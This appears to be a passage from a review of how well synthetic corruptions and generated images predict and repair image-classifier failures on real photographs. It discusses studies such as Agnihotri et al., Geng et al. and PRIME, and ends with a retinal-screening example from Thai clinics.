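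Adversarial training gave mixed results. It raised a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 68.6% and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A. But Taori and colleagues report that another adversarially trained network, with added layers that remove noise, gained 5.7 points on ImageNet-R.

Street scenes allow a closer comparison because the artificial and real conditions have the same names. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares each model's score on artificially altered photographs with its score on photographs taken in bad weather or at night. The models assign a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel.

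| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 changes | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Performance on images with artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than performance on images with artificial fog did, so the name of an image change does not reliably show which real condition it tests. Changing a picture's overall brightness also does little to reproduce night, when headlamps and street lights leave some areas bright and others black.

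The average of 0.76 does not contradict the 0.24 for ImageNet-V2, because the two figures measure different things. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, which rise together whenever one model is better than another, while effective robustness removes that shared effect. Artificial corruptions may therefore be good enough for choosing between a strong and a weak model but poor at showing which of two equally accurate models will perform better in fog. The paper's claim that researchers no longer need to photograph such conditions goes too far, given its own results for fog and night.

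### Errors on generated and real images

Artificial fog and blur are added to existing photographs, whereas a wholly generated image can differ from a photograph in every detail. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, tried to generate images with the same content as real photographs. They took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, had a vision-language model caption each one, and gave the captions to four recent image generators. They trained 90 networks on the generated images alone and tested them on generated images and photographs.

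For each generator, networks that made more errors on generated images also made more on photographs. The relationship was nearly linear, and the error on generated images accounted for up to 92% of the variation in the error on photographs (r² = 0.92). However, the networks ranged from very simple designs to transformers, and such a wide range of quality tends to produce a high correlation. They were also trained only on generated images, while most models under test are trained on photographs. A correlation between total error rates also does not show that a network fails on the same kinds of scene in generated images and photographs.

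The team also built a classifier for which the relationship does not hold. They trained it on generated images with the right labels and on photographs with the labels swapped. It misclassified at most 0.5% of the generated images and 99.25% of the photographs. This is possible because networks can tell the two kinds of image apart, as a separate classifier did almost perfectly, and can therefore apply one rule to generated images and the opposite rule to photographs. Testing only on generated images would not reveal this. Odunlami and colleagues say that such a classifier would almost certainly never arise in normal training.

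They also prove that good results on generated images must carry over to nearby photographs if the classifier's output cannot change too quickly. Suppose a positive output *f(x)* means "bear", a negative one means "cat", and the output changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between images. The answer then cannot change within a distance |f(x)|/L of *x*. If the true rule has the same limit, any photograph close enough to a correctly classified generated image will also get the right label. This guarantee covers almost no photographs for ordinary networks. An invisible pixel change can flip their answers, so the safe distance must be smaller than that change, and photographs are almost never that close to a generated image.

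The largest reported gap between real and synthetic images comes from *The Effects of using created Synthetic images in Computer Vision training* (Smutny and Jones, 2025), which tested VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier, on pictures of cats and dogs. A suitable cat or dog class was among the model's top three answers for 83.4% of the real pictures but only 14.7% of the synthetic ones. For MobileNetV3, a smaller network, the figures were 88.3% and 15.3%.

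Prompts cannot have caused the errors, because the synthetic pictures were rendered in Unreal Engine without any text. Wrong labels are also unlikely, since the researchers knew which animal they had placed in each scene and accepted any relevant class. The more likely causes are the low quality and limited variety of the animals. All 47,864 pictures were made from just 13 cats and 10 dogs, each a 3D model with little detail, so one unconvincing animal can cause about 2,000 errors. The classifiers were also least confident in poor light and against busy backgrounds. Inception-v3 recognised 83% of the more realistic objects that Alcorn and colleagues rendered in ordinary views. The result for cats and dogs is therefore evidence only about these 23 crude 3D models, not about rendered images in general.

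In *How good are deep models in understanding the generated images?*, Borji (2022) tested ten classifiers on 1,862 pictures by DALL·E 2 and Midjourney, collected from Twitter posts and Google searches. The best classifier got about 60% right, compared with 85.4% on ImageNet. Prompts probably explain part of this gap, because people tend to share striking pictures, and the classifiers often failed on drawings and unusual objects. Borji chose pictures that people could recognise, but describes some of the kites as hard for people, and acknowledges that the results cannot separate flaws in the pictures from weaknesses in the classifiers. Sivakumar and colleagues later found that plainly prompted pictures were about as easy to classify as photographs, which suggests that the unusual content lowered accuracy.

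### Weak groups among existing photographs

An ordinary test set can also contain failures that its average accuracy hides. Domino looks for them by using a vision-language model to turn photographs into lists of numbers, grouping difficult photographs with similar numbers, and then finding words that describe each group. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, object that photographs with similar numbers may share nothing that a person could name, and found examples among pictures of faces and birds. Their own program, PRIME, starts with the words:

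1. A tagging model lists what each photograph shows, such as "grass", "snow" or "zoo".
2. For each class, the program measures the classifier's accuracy on photographs that share a tag or a combination of up to four tags.
3. It keeps a combination if enough photographs match and accuracy is far below the class average. In one experiment, the limits were 30 photographs and 30 percentage points.
4. It rejects the combination if any tag is unnecessary. Removing a tag from a pair, for example, must raise accuracy by at least ten points.

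In 88,400 photographs across 17 classes, PRIME found 132 such groups in less than five minutes. The classifier recognised 86.23% of apes overall but only 41.88% of black apes hanging from a branch.

With 100 tags there are about four million combinations of up to four, so some groups will look difficult by chance, even though most combinations match too few photographs to count. Rezaei and colleagues therefore looked for the same tags in photographs that the search had not used, and accuracy was low there too. They also generated 50 images from each of several descriptions. The classifier did worse on images generated from descriptions of difficult groups than on those from descriptions of easy ones, so in these cases failures on photographs predicted failures on generated images. The researchers had tuned the generator to the same photographs, which probably made the agreement closer.

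PRIME can only find failures on photographs already in the test set. If the set has no Persian cats in snow, a tester can look for some in a larger collection. Wiles and colleagues confirmed some of their text-guided failures with an ordinary image search. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) retrieved many more photographs from LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images. They either searched the captions for a class name or used CLIP to find images that matched a phrase.

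Geng and colleagues wanted training images, so a tester would have to change their procedure. They kept only the 30% of images that best matched their label according to CLIP, which would discard many of the odd pictures a tester needs. Captions are also unreliable labels, so people would have to check the results. The tester should retrieve ordinary pictures of Persian cats in the same way, because otherwise a drop in accuracy might come from the change of source rather than the snow.

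### Training on generated images

To repair a model, a developer can add the generated images it misclassified, with their correct labels, to the training data. The repair has worked only if the model then does better on real photographs. Better accuracy on new images from the same generator could mean that the model has learned to recognise that generator's style. The most careful evidence about accuracy on photographs comes from experiments that trained models on generated images of the right classes, without first selecting the ones that a model got wrong.

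Geng and colleagues took a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B and trained it further on either photographs retrieved from that collection or images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator trained on the same collection. They evaluated the model by training a final layer on real photographs from each benchmark and testing it on other photographs from the same benchmark. In identifying aircraft types, accuracy was 64.9% with no extra images, 68.7% with 139,000 generated images and 82.7% with as many retrieved photographs. It took 500,000 generated images to match the accuracy reached with 15,000 retrieved photographs.

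Generated images improved accuracy on real aircraft, but far less than photographs did. On three other benchmarks, including ImageNet, they sometimes made the model worse when it had no new final layer. Mixing generated aircraft images with the retrieved photographs was also worse than using the photographs alone.

The team tested whether artefacts or wrong content caused the difference. They added noise to the retrieved photographs and used Stable Diffusion to remove it, which preserves most of the content but introduces the generator's artefacts. For aircraft, even the mildest version lowered accuracy. Versions with strong artefacts were still better training images than those generated from text, so the content mattered too. For example, an Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated images often showed the wrong arrangement. If the classifier relied on the engines, a search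 for failures would tend to select such images, and retraining on them would teach the classifier the generator's mistakes.

Smutny and Jones added rendered images to real training sets and tested the resulting models only on real images. The table gives the accuracy after training on real images alone and on the best mixture they found.

| Task and network | Real images only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|
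| Cats and dogs, VGG16 | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Cats and dogs, MobileNetV3 | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| Weld defects, VGG16 | 82.1% | 86.8% |
| Weld defects, MobileNetV3 | 83.9% | 84.2% |

Only one combination improved clearly, by about 19 of 400 test images. That gain is probably overstated, because the researchers tried many mixtures and reported the one with the best test score. Rendered images alone were a poor substitute for photographs of welds. Networks trained only on rendered images scored 61.4% and 40.2%. About 70% of the welds in the dataset were defective, so a program that always answered "defect" would probably have done better.

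DeepAugment gave a larger and clearer gain of 6.1 points on ImageNet-R, although its images are distorted photographs that keep their original labels. The same training barely helped with French shopfronts, which shows the limit of this kind of repair. Training on generated images should help most when they vary in the same way as the images the model is used on.

To learn whether the failures themselves are useful, a developer would have to compare them with an equal number of ordinary images from the same generator and with retrieved photographs that fit the same description. Photographs of flies on flowers are plentiful and would probably work better. Geng and colleagues suggest that generated images may be most valuable for combinations that are rare or absent in the generator's training data. Many scenes that fool classifiers may be such combinations.

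### A failure in the clinic

Taori and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both mention a classifier that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. When health care providers in Thailand used it, it performed worse than its developers' laboratory tests had suggested. Hendrycks and colleagues give this as an example of how variations in equipment, time and place can affect a model.

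Generated images might have given some warning. Testers can easily simulate blur and poor lighting, and the results for real blur suggest that such tests are informative. However, they would have had to guess which conditions differed in the clinics, and the results for fog show that a simulated condition can be a poor match for the real one. With 400 correctly labelled photographs from the clinics, the developers could have estimated the classifier's accuracy there to within about five percentage points, without having to guess which conditions differed.
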